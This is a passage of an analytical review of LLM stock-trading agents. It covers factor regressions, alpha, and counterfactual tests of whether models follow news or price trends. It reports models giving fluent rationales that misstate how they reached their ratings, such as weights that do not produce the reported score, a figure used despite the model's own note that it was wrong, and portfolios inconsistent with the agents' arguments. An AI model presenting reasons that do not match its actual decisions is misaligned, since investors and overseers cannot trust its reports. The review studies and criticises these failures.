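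The prompt required an answer followed by a reason. A model that copied a false "bearish" from the first sentence then had to explain it using a report that was mostly bullish. If the rating is real, copying it is much harder to notice, because the rest of the report contains arguments that support it.

A model can also pick up the price trend by copying analysts. If analysts prefer recent winners, the model's ratings will follow past returns even if it never uses prices. In a decision regression that left out the analyst's rating, some of this copying would appear as a momentum effect.

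Agreeing with the analysts did not make the models good forecasters either. Hu and Zhao divided the stocks' later returns into 30% bullish, 30% bearish and 40% neutral. The analysts' ratings were right 33% of the time, and most models did about the same with those ratings in the prompt. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40% of the time. Removing sentences with strong opinions raised the best model's accuracy to 37.7%, above the analysts' but still below 40%.

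### Fluent reports with wrong numbers

Good prose can also hide plain mistakes. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, the CNMV, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 stocks in the main Spanish index every month from April 2025 to January 2026. They used three procedures. The first was a simple prompt that left the method to the model. The second was a structured prompt that set weights of 20% each for valuation and growth and 15% each for financial health, technical indicators, sector conditions and sentiment. Recent price performance made up 60% of the technical category, or 9% of the total. In the third, the two economists reviewed the structured answers and had the models correct the errors.

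The answers were coherent and persuasive but sometimes contained elementary mistakes. One used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG for the unrelated Amadeus IT Group. Another cited a closing price of 18.40 that was not in the available data. Some treated a low price-earnings ratio as a bad sign, and some gave every bank the same default score of 0.85. One included a note that its return-on-equity figure was wrong but still used the figure. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call this the "fluency trap", because coherent explanations keep readers from noticing wrong numbers. They give no error rates, so it is unclear how common the mistakes were. They report fewer mistakes by January 2026, though the same kinds still occurred.

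The arithmetic errors matter most for identifying a trend follower. In one case, a model reported a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56. Because the total doesn't follow from its parts, the weights don't describe how the model arrived at the score. A reader therefore can't conclude that the trend hardly mattered just because valuation has a 20% weight and recent price performance has 9%. Something else must have contributed to the score, and the paper doesn't establish what.

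Returns were higher when the models had better guidance. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk built portfolios that bought the five highest-scoring stocks and bet against the five lowest. The portfolios beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month with the simple prompt, 2.24% with the structured one and 3.04% after the human corrections. However, the corrections did not improve the models' predictions of which stocks would beat the index, which were right 57.9% of the time before and 57.1% after. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 56.9% to 54.3% while its excess return doubled. With only ten months of data and ten stocks in each portfolio, the higher returns are weak evidence that removing the errors led to better choices.

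### Scoring the reasoning

Another way to check a rationale is to grade its reasoning. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* for teams of models that proposed portfolios, criticised one another's proposals and revised their own. The models had different roles, such as judging company valuations or reading price patterns. GPT-5 scored their arguments from 0 to 1 on logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and causal reasoning.

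Over 210 runs, the average score had a correlation of 0.03 with the portfolio's return and 0.07 with its Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe interest rate divided by the volatility. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero. But this was a weak test, because the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.023 around a mean of 0.84, so there were few examples of bad reasoning to compare with the good.

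More detailed prompts raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.84, but the average quarterly return barely changed, at 4.2% with the basic prompts and 4.1% with the detailed ones. The detailed prompts required agents to cite evidence, make causal claims and name possible confounders, and GPT-5 gave higher scores for much the same things. A higher score may therefore mean only that the agents followed the writing instructions. The detailed prompts did affect the portfolios, which held about twice as much cash and fluctuated less.

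The scoring would also presumably penalize "Buy, because it has gone up" for naming no cause, even if that were the faithful explanation. The agent that read price patterns often scored poorly on causal reasoning because it drew causal conclusions from correlations. Huang and colleagues point out that momentum is a statistical pattern with no agreed cause, and that demanding causal language can push agents into such claims.

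In one set of 17 runs that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5-mini, the main problem in 10 was that agents argued coherently but proposed portfolios inconsistent with their arguments. A reader who graded only the arguments would have missed the inconsistency.

### Advice that looks personal

A rationale can mention many inputs even if the decision depends mainly on one. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, call this "heuristic collapse" and study it in investment advice. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, goals and willingness to take risks varied almost independently. Four GPT models divided each client's money among 20 products, such as bonds, index funds and savings accounts, and explained how the client's profile led to the choice.

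Ross and Lo then fitted a statistical model that predicted each allocation from the client's details. They calculated every detail's share $s_j$ of the total predictive weight and measured concentration as

$$FC = \sum_j s_j^2$$

which is 1 if a single detail determines everything and close to zero if many details matter equally. For GPT-4o's allocations to shares, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 88% of the weight. FC was 0.78, nearly all of it from that one detail, since 0.88² is about 0.77. Risk tolerance carried 69% of the weight for GPT-5.4 Nano and about 55% for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini, so the newer models took more of the profile into account.

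Cautious clients should usually own fewer shares, so relying heavily on risk tolerance isn't obviously a mistake. Ross and Lo object that advisers must also consider whether a client can afford losses, which depends on income, savings and how soon the client needs the money. The experiment involved no share prices, so it applies to trend-based stock reports only by analogy.

Web search widened the gap between GPT-5.4 Nano's rationales and its portfolio decisions. Ross and Lo had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro compare rationales written with and without search, and the judges rated the version with search as better tailored to the client in 87% of comparisons. But search also made the portfolios more alike, raising the average similarity between two clients' portfolios from 0.33 to 0.42, where 1 means identical. For GPT-4o, search made the rationales worse and left the similarity unchanged.

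Ross and Lo used language models to grade the text, as did Huang and colleagues, while Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk assessed the chatbots' answers themselves. None of these comparisons measures how often investors mistake a trend-based report for analysis. A direct test would give readers pairs of reports on the same stock, one with a rating computed from past returns and the other with a rating based on the company's accounts, without revealing which was which. Both reports would need the same rating and equally accurate facts, so that readers could tell them apart only by their reasoning.

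## What investment returns can and cannot reveal

An investor can't tell from a report's text whether its rating came from the price trend or from analysis, so they might judge the model by its results instead. But a portfolio that beats the market doesn't prove that the model understood the companies in it. The portfolio may have held a lot of stock in a good year, favoured a style that happened to do well, or been lucky. Economists separate these explanations with a factor regression, which compares the portfolio's returns with those of a few broad groups of stocks.

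### Exposures and alpha

A factor is the return on a portfolio built by a simple rule, without judging individual companies. Wang uses four factors: market, size, growth and momentum. The market factor is the return on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, minus the return on Treasury bills, which are short-term US government debt and about as safe as cash. The size factor is the return on small companies minus the return on the S&P 500 fund. The growth factor is the return on the Nasdaq 100, an index with many technology firms, minus the return on the same fund. For the momentum factor, Wang ranks the benchmark's 56 stocks by their return from six months ago to one month ago, then subtracts the return on the worst third from the return on the best third.

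The regression fits the portfolio's daily returns to these factors:

$$R_t - T_t = \alpha + \beta_M M_t + \beta_S S_t + \beta_G G_t + \beta_U U_t + e_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the portfolio's return on day *t*, $T_t$ is the return on Treasury bills, and $M_t$, $S_t$, $G_t$ and $U_t$ are the market, size, growth and momentum factors. Each $\beta$ is a factor exposure, which is how many points the portfolio tends to move when that factor rises by one point. The intercept $\alpha$, or alpha, is the average return that the exposures don't explain, and economists usually convert it to a yearly figure.

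Suppose a portfolio returns 15% more than Treasury bills in a year when the market factor returns 12%. It seems to have beaten the market by three points. But its market exposure was 0.8, and it also had an exposure of 0.5 to momentum, which returned 8%. With no exposure to size or growth, its alpha is

$$15 - (0.8 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 8) = 15 - 13.6 = 1.4$$

So 13.6 of the 15 points came from holding the market and recent winners. The remaining 1.4 points could easily be chance. Each of Wang's runs lasts about a year, and its alpha typically has a standard error of 7.2 points, so an alpha of 1.4% has a 95% interval from about −13% to +16%.

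More data would help only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of years. An investor would need $(7.2/1.5)^2 \approx 23$ years of similar returns for a true alpha of 3% a year to be twice its standard error.

### No significant alpha in 91 runs

None of Wang's 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest *t*-statistic in either direction was 1.79. A single run could hardly have produced a significant result, so the average alpha is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. This nearly rules out a positive average, though one model could still have some skill.

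In the median run, the exposures accounted for 78% of the return, counting the size of each part whether it was a gain or a loss. In the example above, the figure would be 13.6 out of 15, or 91%.

In the bear market of 2022, low exposure to stocks could pass for skill. The S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%, while all six models did better on average and two made small gains. But the agents had only 44% of their money in stocks on an average day, so these results don't prove that they foresaw the fall. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the best average, a gain of 1.4%, which is roughly what Treasury bills paid. That figure comes from a single run with four trades all year and a market exposure of 0.01.

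Returns also depend on luck. In six blind runs on the 2026 market, GPT-5.6 Luna made 1.5%, 6.1%, 7.3%, 7.4%, 8.6% and 16.1%, while the S&P 500 fund made 12.1%. Anyone who saw only the 16.1% run would think the model had beaten the index. Across all models, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so one run per model is a poor basis for ranking them.

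Alpha, too, measures more than stock picking. The regression assumes that exposures stay constant throughout a period, but in 2020 the agents sold most of their stock during the crash and were slow to buy it back. Alpha therefore includes losses from bad timing. The average alphas that year, −8.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and −9.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, may reflect when the agents held stocks more than which ones they held.

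### Comparing trades with random ones

Wang tests stock picking more directly by looking at individual trades. A run can have more than 200 of them. A program replaces the stock in every purchase and sale with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and direction the same, and repeats this 1,000 times. An agent without skill should do better than about half of these random versions. The average run did better than 54% of them. Seven of the 91 runs were in the top 5% and six were in the bottom 5%. Chance alone would put four or five in each group.

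The result for whole portfolios was similar. When Wang replaced each holding with a random stock from the same sector, the agents' returns were on average at the 48th percentile of these random portfolios. When the replacements could come from any sector, the agents' returns were at the 55th percentile, so the agents may have gained a little from their choice of sectors.

Random swaps are a fairer comparison than the index, because a list of today's largest companies tends to beat the index. Twenty trading days after a trade, the stocks the agents had bought were 1.01 points ahead of the S&P 500 fund and the stocks they had sold were 0.94 points ahead, so the purchases' lead over the fund is little evidence of skill.

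Returns also can't show whether a strategy follows the trend. Wang tests two rules that use only past prices. In 2026, the moving-average rule returned 19.0%, more than every model, while a rule that buys stocks when they rise above their 20-day high lost 6.5%. In 2022, the moving-average rule lost 5.9% and did worse than five of the six models. Wang reports only returns for these rules, not alphas, so much of the 19.0% may have come from exposure to the market and to momentum.

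### Beating the index without good stock picking

Zhu and colleagues split returns in a different way, starting from what each model held. For every trading day, they fit the returns of all the stocks to the stocks' features:

$$r_{i,t} = f_t + \sum_k x_{i,k,t-1}\,\lambda_{k,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

The common return $f_t$ is the part that all stocks share, $x_{i,k,t-1}$ is again the stock's score on feature *k*, and $\lambda_{k,t}$ is the return associated with one unit of that score that day. The rest of the return, $\varepsilon_{i,t}$, is specific to the stock. If a stock rises 3% when the common return is 1% and its features explain another 1%, the specific part is 1%. A portfolio with a tenth of its money in that stock gains 0.1 percentage points of selection alpha.

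Nine of the ten models had negative selection alpha between January 2024 and April 2026. The table shows five of the ten, with figures in percentage points over the whole period.

| Model | Total | Selection alpha | Style features | Common return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
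| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +23.4 | −38.5 | +23.6 | +38.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

On the benchmark's leaderboard, five models beat the index, which gained 36.9%. Qwen3.6-Plus came first with 85.3%, although its selection alpha was slightly negative. The leaderboard uses the median of several runs and the table uses averages, so their figures can differ a lot. GPT-5.5, for example, has a return of 61.3% on the leaderboard. Zhu and colleagues give no standard errors for selection alpha, so we can't tell whether the gap between +0.2 and −0.7 is more than chance.

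The large negative values are harder to dismiss, but bad stock picking may not be the only cause. The four models with the worst selection alpha also traded the most, with annual turnover of 73 to 101 times the portfolio, compared with at most 44 for the other six. Buying costs 0.05% and selling 0.15%, so turnover of 100 could cost 10% to 20% of the portfolio's value a year, depending on how turnover is counted. The three parts must sum to the total return, so these costs probably lower selection alpha.

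The style features, all computed from prices and volumes, added between 12 and 29 points for every model. So in this market, the models made money from the kind of price history they favoured, and most lost money on whatever else went into their choices.

### Three studies that found alpha

Chen and Pu (2026) report better results in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*. They had an unnamed leading US model search the web before each market opening and rate about 1,000 large US stocks from −5 to +5. Between April 2025 and January 2026, a portfolio of the 20 best-rated stocks, updated daily, gained about 50%, against 26% for the index. The model could not have memorised the outcomes, because they had not happened when it rated the stocks.

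Chen and Pu's regression has six factors, including momentum. Their preliminary draft gives alpha as 0.184% a day (*t* = 2.46) in the text but 0.334% (*t* = 2.96) in the tables, or about 46% and 84% a year. The portfolio's momentum exposure is slightly negative and not significant in either version, and they conclude that the model was not just picking recent winners. It did give low ratings to recent losers, since the 20 worst-rated stocks had a momentum exposure of −0.71, but those ratings did not predict significantly worse returns after adjusting for the factors.

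The regression gives the top 20 a market exposure of only about 0.3, which is strange for a portfolio fully invested in large, fast-growing companies. Chen and Pu describe the portfolio as defensive, but the stocks with the highest average ratings were Broadcom and Nvidia. A more likely explanation is that Chen and Pu measure returns from one opening to the next, while the standard daily factors run from close to close. The two periods overlap for only part of each day, so the regression underestimates the exposure and counts some of the market's rise as alpha. If the true exposure were 1, alpha would be about 0.1 points a day lower. The mismatch might also hide some momentum exposure in the top 20, though the regression still detected it in the bottom 20.

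Trading costs also matter because the portfolio replaced 57.4% of its stocks on an average day. Chen and Pu assume costs of about 1.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade. Wang assumes at least 5, which would cost this portfolio about 0.06 percentage points a day. Together, the two adjustments would leave roughly 0.03 points of the smaller alpha and 0.18 of the larger one. The model may well have found a real signal, but these numbers don't establish how large it is.

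Quantpedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* summarises a test by Steven Edwards, who gave GPT-4o 100 investor personas, including value, momentum and contrarian investors. Each persona named fifty US stocks, and Edwards built a portfolio from the fifty named most often. The portfolio, weighted by company size, returned 29.5% a year over 561 trading days from January 2024, compared with 15.3% for an S&P 500 fund. Its alpha, the return not explained by six factors including momentum, was about 10% a year (*t* = 3.27).

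By the usual standard, this is better evidence of skill than any of Wang's runs. Yet the personas named the stocks from memory, without current accounts, news or prices to analyse. A single neutral prompt produced 92% of the same portfolio, so the investment philosophies hardly mattered. Edwards thinks GPT-4o simply listed the companies most prominent in the media. He thinks the alpha most likely came from a surge in large technology shares that the six factors don't fully capture. But he accepts that results from one market cycle can't rule out useful information in the training data.

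Anic, Barbon and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Systematic Investing*, come closest to measuring what reading the news adds to a price trend. At the end of each month, a fixed rule selected the fifth of S&P 500 stocks with the best momentum, about 100 companies. An OpenAI model then read the past day's news about each one and estimated the chance that its rise would continue. The strategy bought the 50 stocks with the highest scores and gave each a weight of

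$$W_i = E_i\,\eta^{s_i}$$

where $E_i$ is the stock's ordinary weight based on company size, $s_i$ is its score on a scale from −1 to +1, and $\eta$ is 5. The best possible score therefore multiplied a stock's weight by five and the worst divided it by five, before a final rescaling and a 15% cap on any single stock.

Anic and colleagues chose these settings from 512 combinations using data through 2023, then tested them on data from January 2024 to March 2025, after the model's training cutoff. With trading costs of 2 basis points, the resulting strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.06 and an annual return of 30%, compared with 0.79 and 24% for the plain momentum strategy. But its alpha relative to the plain strategy was 3.26% a year and significant only at the 10% level.

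Some of the gain may also come from momentum. Stocks without news received a neutral score, and ties went to the stock with the better past return, so the selected 50 may have included more of the strongest winners. But the Sharpe ratio also improved when the strategy kept all 100 stocks and used the scores only to set their weights, which suggests that the model got something useful from the news.

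| Study | Stocks | Test period | Trading costs | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | 56 large US companies | 2020, 2022 and 2026 | At least 5 basis points per trade | −2.3% a year on average, not significant |
| Zhu and colleagues | 300 large Chinese companies | January 2024 to April 2026 | 5 basis points to buy, 15 to sell | Negative for nine of ten models |
| Chen and Pu | About 1,000 large US companies | April 2025 to January 2026 | Estimated at about 1.6 basis points per trade | 0.184% or 0.334% a day |
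| Quantpedia, on Edwards's test | 50 members of the S&P 500 | 561 trading days from January 2024 | None mentioned | About 10% a year |
| Anic and colleagues | S&P 500 stocks with high momentum | January 2024 to March 2025 | 2 basis points per trade | 3.26% a year over plain momentum |

Better information may partly explain the better results, at least for Chen and Pu. Their model could search the whole web, while Wang's agents saw at most three headlines per stock. But all three positive results come from US markets since 2024, and none of the tests includes a long bear market.

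### Longer tests

Strategies in which a language model decides when to buy and sell showed an advantage over short periods with a few stocks, but lost much of it when tested over two decades and more than 100 stocks. They held too little stock in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones, where they lost heavily.

Wang objects that a test this long has to use years the models have read about. That is a good reason to distrust high returns, but it doesn't easily explain why the returns got worse, since knowing what happened should help a model. The losses in falling markets differ from Wang's results for 2022, when large cash holdings protected the agents. How a model behaves in a bear market may depend on the prompt and the trading rules as much as on the model.

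### From exposures back to reasons

Even an exact measurement of a portfolio's exposures would not explain why the model chose its stocks. An analyst who studies only earnings will often buy shares that have already risen, because prices tend to rise both before good results are published and on the day they come out. The regression will then show an exposure to momentum, even if the analyst never looked at a price chart. The analyst may also have good fundamental reasons to keep holding a stock that has risen, such as a new product that is still gaining customers.

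A model can also follow prices without its portfolio showing momentum exposure. The usual momentum factor leaves out the latest month, but the models in the forecasting experiments relied mostly on the latest returns. If a stock was flat for eleven months and then rose 20%, its momentum is zero by the standard measure. A model that bought it because of last month's rise would be following the price, but a portfolio of such stocks might show no momentum exposure. The features that Zhu and colleagues use also cover short-term movements, which is how they found that the language models preferred stocks with high intraday momentum.

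A regression on returns can also miss a preference that is obvious in the trades. Wang's decision regressions found that good news made purchases more likely for every model that traded actively. To see whether this affected returns, Wang built a news factor, defined as the return on the third of stocks with the best news scores minus the return on the third with the worst. Only 10 of the 91 runs had a significant positive exposure to it. Adding this and two other news factors to the regression left the share of variation in returns that it explained in the median run unchanged at 66%.

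A lack of alpha also does not prove that a model did no analysis. In an efficient market, prices already reflect what is publicly known. An analyst may correctly predict that a company's profits will grow by 20% and still earn no alpha, because other investors expected the same growth and had already bid up the share price. On the days when Wang's agents traded, a stock's news score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with its return relative to the S&P 500 fund over the next five days, so a model that followed the news closely would have gained almost nothing from it.

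Two models could hold the same ten stocks all year, one because the shares had risen and the other because earnings had grown. Their returns, exposures and alphas would be identical. To tell them apart, someone would have to change the price history or the earnings the models are shown and see which model's orders changed.

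## Changing the news or the price trend and watching the recommendation

A counterfactual test changes one input, holds the others fixed and records whether the recommendation changes. To compare the influence of prices and news, a researcher has to change each separately and also test combinations of the changes.

### Crossing prices with news

The basic experiment needs one company, a rising and a falling price history, and a good and a bad headline. They combine into four prompts that are otherwise identical. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, the researcher sends every prompt many times and records the share of "buy" answers. The results might look like these invented ones:

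| | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Rising price | 90% | 80% |
| Falling price | 30% | 20% |

Let $p_{RG}$ be the share of buys with a rising price and good news, $p_{FB}$ the share with a falling price and bad news, and so on. The price effect is the average difference between the rows, and the news effect is the average difference between the columns:

$$E_{\text{price}} = \frac{p_{RG}+p_{RB}}{2} - \frac{p_{FG}+p_{FB}}{2} \qquad E_{\text{news}} = \frac{p_{RG}+p_{FG}}{2} - \frac{p_{RB}+p_{FB}}{2}$$

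The price effect is 85 − 25 = 60 points, and the news effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$E_{\text{price}} - E_{\text{news}} = p_{RB} - p_{FG}$$

or 80 − 30 = 50 points. So the two conflict cases alone determine which effect is larger. The gap between the other two cells, 90 − 20 = 70 points, is the sum of the effects and would be the same for a model that responded mostly to news.

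With *n* independent answers per cell, each effect has a standard error of

$$SE = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum \frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where the sum runs over the four cells. For 200 answers per cell, this is at most 3.5 points. With the shares in the example it is 2.8 points, so the news effect has a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 15.5. This model does respond to news, but much less than to the price.

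The averages can hide a headline effect that depends on the price trend. If the shares are 85% with either headline after a price rise, and 35% and 15% after a fall, the average effects are also 60 points for the price trend and 10 for the headline. But the headline has no effect after a rise and a 20-point effect after a fall. A researcher should therefore report all four shares.

Two hundred answers about one company are also much weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Suppose the true news effect varies between companies with a standard deviation of 15 points. Asking about one company 200 times estimates the effect for a typical company with a standard error of about 15 points, while asking about 200 companies once each reduces it to below 4. If the model's settings make it give the same answer every time, 200 answers contain no more information than one.

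The size of each effect also depends on how strong the edits are. If the price rises by 3% and the headline reports an accounting fraud, almost any model will seem to follow the news. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded a single stock position. All three sold their whole position after a single fabricated headline, and at least one also tended to sell when the price fell. But once a headline makes every answer "sell", a price change can't raise the proportion of "sell" answers any further, so the most dramatic headlines are useless for comparing the two effects.

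Testing several sizes of price change and several degrees of bad news would make a better comparison. The researcher could then find how large a price rise offsets the effect of a given profit warning on the recommendation, which is easier to interpret than a pair of percentages.

### Edited histories in *Profit Mirage*

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, made counterfactual edits to the inputs of five published trading systems, all running on GPT-4o. They chose ten large US companies, including Apple, Tesla and Nvidia, and 30 dates for each between January 2022 and June 2023, mostly around important events. Some edits changed or removed an event such as an earnings report. Others replaced the prices with historical averages or a random series, or altered technical indicators and valuation ratios.

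They compared the predictions before and after the edits with three measures. Prediction consistency is the share of predictions that stayed the same:

$$PC = \frac{M}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of predictions, and *M* is the number that were the same with the real and the edited data. Confidence invariance uses only those *M* predictions and measures how steady the system's confidence *s* remained, with a prime marking the value from the edited data:

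$$CI = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} |s_j - s'_j|$$

The input dependency score compares the full probabilities of the possible predictions:

$$IDS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_a P_i(a)\,\ln\frac{P_i(a)}{P'_i(a)}$$

The inner sum, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the probabilities of "buy", "hold" and "sell" move from 70%, 20% and 10% to 30%, 30% and 40%, the divergence is 0.37.

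| System | Prediction consistency | Confidence invariance | Input dependency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMem | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| QuantAgent | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| FinAgent | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| FinCON | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| TradingAgents | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same after the edits. Li and colleagues conclude that the systems mainly recite memorised patterns instead of analysing the data. The results fit that explanation, but they also fit a system that follows prices without having memorised anything, because such a system would keep its prediction whenever only the news changed. Separate figures for news edits and price edits could distinguish the two explanations, but they report only combined figures.

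The consistency figures also lack a baseline from repeated runs on unedited data. If a system answers "buy", "hold" and "sell" with chances of 70%, 20% and 10%, two runs of the same prompt agree only 54% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2$). A different answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change.

Low consistency doesn't prove good analysis either. FactFin, Li and colleagues' own system, has a model write trading rules as program code, and its consistency is between 0.24 and 0.34. But a search procedure selected those rules partly for low consistency, and a program that chose among the three actions at random would score 0.33. FactFin's high input dependency scores, all above 0.75, suggest it isn't guessing, but a rule that reversed its position after every small price change could also score well.

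### The Nvidia and Tesla edits

Two of the published examples come close to the separate edits that a crossed experiment needs. In one, Li and colleagues rewrote Nvidia's earnings report of 25 May 2022 and left the prices and indicators unchanged. The edited report's growth rates follow from the real figures.

| Item | Real report | Edited report |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.29 billion, up 46% in a year | $7.64 billion, up 35% |
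| Data centre revenue | $3.75 billion, up 83% | $3.05 billion, up 49% |
| Gaming revenue | $3.62 billion, up 31% | $2.95 billion, up 7% |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $8.10 billion | $7.50 billion |

The edited text said total and data centre revenue were below expectations and mentioned concerns about slowing growth, but it still described a company growing by a third. An analyst predicting the next day's price would probably turn negative, while one deciding whether to own the company for three years might not. An unchanged recommendation is a failure only if the test specifies which question the model had to answer.

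The other example reversed Tesla's price trend around its earnings report of 19 October 2022 and left the news alone.

| Input | Real data | Edited data |
|---|---|---|
| Five daily prices (dollars) | 221.72, 204.99, 219.35, 220.19, 222.04 | 239.09, 232.83, 226.11, 229.56, 226.62 |
| RSI | 28.0 | 47.8 |
| MACD | −18.26 | −0.93 |
| 50-day average (dollars) | 274.17 | 271.63 |
| 200-day average (dollars) | 283.23 | 289.15 |

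The real prices, which Li and colleagues describe as an upward trend, rose only 0.1% overall, and the edited prices fell 5.2%. Yet the RSI rose from what traders call oversold to neutral, and the MACD became much less negative. A system that relied on these indicators would have detected an improvement even though the prices declined.

The averages are also impossible if only the five listed prices changed. All five edited prices are higher than the real ones, by $65.92 in total, so the 50-day average should have risen by $1.32 (65.92/50), but it fell by $2.54. The 200-day average should have risen by $0.33, but it rose by $5.92.

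If a prompt changes the price series but not the numbers that depend on it, the system's answer doesn't support any conclusion about price trends. A researcher should edit the price series first and then recalculate every dependent number, including valuation ratios and the distance from the past year's high. Headlines that mention the share price have to change too, so it is difficult to edit the price while leaving the news entirely alone.

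### Removing the news

An ablation removes one kind of input and compares the results. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did this with agents that traded 20 large US stocks daily from March to June 2025. Each agent saw up to five recent articles per stock, then received fundamentals for the stocks it chose to study further. The ablation removed first the news and then the fundamentals as well. Kimi K2 returned 1.9% with full information, 1.4% without news and 0.6% without either input. GPT-OSS-120B returned −1.2% both with and without news, and −3.4% without either input.

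They conclude that both inputs play an important role. For news, this rests on a loss of half a point for one model and no loss for the other. Three runs of the same model on these stocks had a standard deviation of 1.7 points for Kimi K2 and 3.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. If each version of the ablation also used three runs with a similar spread, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

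$$\sqrt{\frac{1.7^2}{3} + \frac{1.7^2}{3}} \approx 1.4$$

points for Kimi K2 and 3.2 for GPT-OSS-120B. The paper also gives three different returns for GPT-OSS-120B with all its inputs, −0.4%, −0.9% and −1.2%. The highest and lowest of these are 0.8 points apart, which is more than the half point that Kimi K2 lost without news.

The "fundamentals" in StockBench are also a poor contrast to price data because they include the highest and lowest price of the past year, and the market value, price-earnings ratio and dividend yield all depend on the current price. Removing them also removes some information about the price trend. No version of the test removes the fundamentals while keeping the news, so the effect of removing the fundamentals alone is unknown.

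Wang ran a larger test on rta-bench-1. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash traded the markets of 2020, 2022 and 2026 blind, in 18 runs with three seeds for each model and period. Each run had a partner with the same model, period and seed but no news. In another 18 runs, every stock with news received a different stock's news, relabelled with the receiving stock's alias. These swapped runs are a better control than the runs without news, because they keep the usual amount of news in the prompt and change only which company it is attached to.

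| Benchmark | Model | Change to the inputs | Change in return (points) | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | Kimi K2 | No news | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| StockBench | Kimi K2 | No news or fundamentals | −1.3 | 1.4 |
| StockBench | GPT-OSS-120B | No news | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| StockBench | GPT-OSS-120B | No news or fundamentals | −2.2 | 3.2 |
| rta-bench-1 | Two models together | No news | −0.3 | 1.6 |
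| rta-bench-1 | Two models together | Another company's news | −2.2 | 1.6 |

Wang's 95% intervals run from −3.4 to +2.7 points without news and from −5.3 to +1.1 with another company's news. StockBench's results for news fall well inside the first interval. The two benchmarks' conclusions therefore differ more than their numbers do. All six changes are smaller than 1.5 standard errors.

Wang's result deserves more weight because it covers three very different markets and pairs every run with its own baseline. StockBench covers only four months, and its model rankings depended heavily on the period. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest return of any model from January to April 2025 and the highest from May to August. Still, Wang tested only two models, and the intervals are wide enough to include a three-point benefit from news.

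Getting a precise answer from returns would take far more runs. Wang's interval implies that the difference in returns between paired runs has a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, so reducing the standard error to half a point would take $(6.6/0.5)^2$, or about 174 pairs.

### Unchanged returns and changed decisions

Suppose an agent buys a bank's stock when it can read the news and a retailer's when it can't, and both stocks rise 6%. The ablation shows no difference in return, even though the news determined which stock the agent bought.

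Something similar happened in Wang's runs. Without news, GPT-5.6 Luna held 13.9 percentage points more of its money in stocks, while Gemini 3.5 Flash held 6.4 points less. The average change across both models was an increase of 3.8 points, which was not statistically significant. The average alone would suggest that removing the news made little difference to how much the agents invested. The worst five-day loss was measurably larger without news, by 0.8 points.

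The agents gave news as their reason for 29% of the baseline decisions. The similar returns also do not contradict those explanations, because an agent can buy in response to a headline that does not help predict the price.

In a smaller study of nine stocks and index funds, Wang removed only the headlines and left GPT-5.6 Luna the numerical news score and the warning flags for events such as a fraud investigation. The model then held 4.3 points less in stocks, with an interval from −6.9 to −1.6, so the wording of the headlines seems to have influenced how much it invested even when it had a numerical summary. In the larger study, which removed the score and the flags as well, it held more stock. The shorter list of stocks may explain the difference, or the model may have been reacting to the flags.

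Comparing decisions directly would avoid much of this uncertainty, but decisions from two complete runs are hard to compare because the first changed order alters the cash and holdings in every later prompt. The portfolios can then diverge even if the news never affects another choice. A cleaner method is to take each recorded prompt, edit the news, and ask for that one decision again with the portfolio unchanged. The researcher can then compare the number of orders that change with the number that change when the model answers the original prompt twice.

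### Adding a signal that predicts nothing

Adding an input can affect an agent, whatever the input contains. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B traded StockBench's stocks over the same 82 days in 150 backtests, with five seeds for each set-up. Some prompts included forecasts from a separate model trained on price series. These forecasts got the direction right only 49.3% of the time, but they lowered Kimi K2's return by 2.94 points (*p* = 0.016) and raised Qwen's by 1.75 points (*p* = 0.069).

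Two versions of the forecasting model disagreed on 37.2% of their predictions, but switching between them changed the average return by only 0.40 points for Kimi K2 and 0.09 for Qwen. The format and timing of the forecasts seemed to matter more. Withholding forecasts in volatile periods was associated with a difference of 3.12 points for Kimi K2, and its best result came from adding a written description of the market to these selective forecasts.

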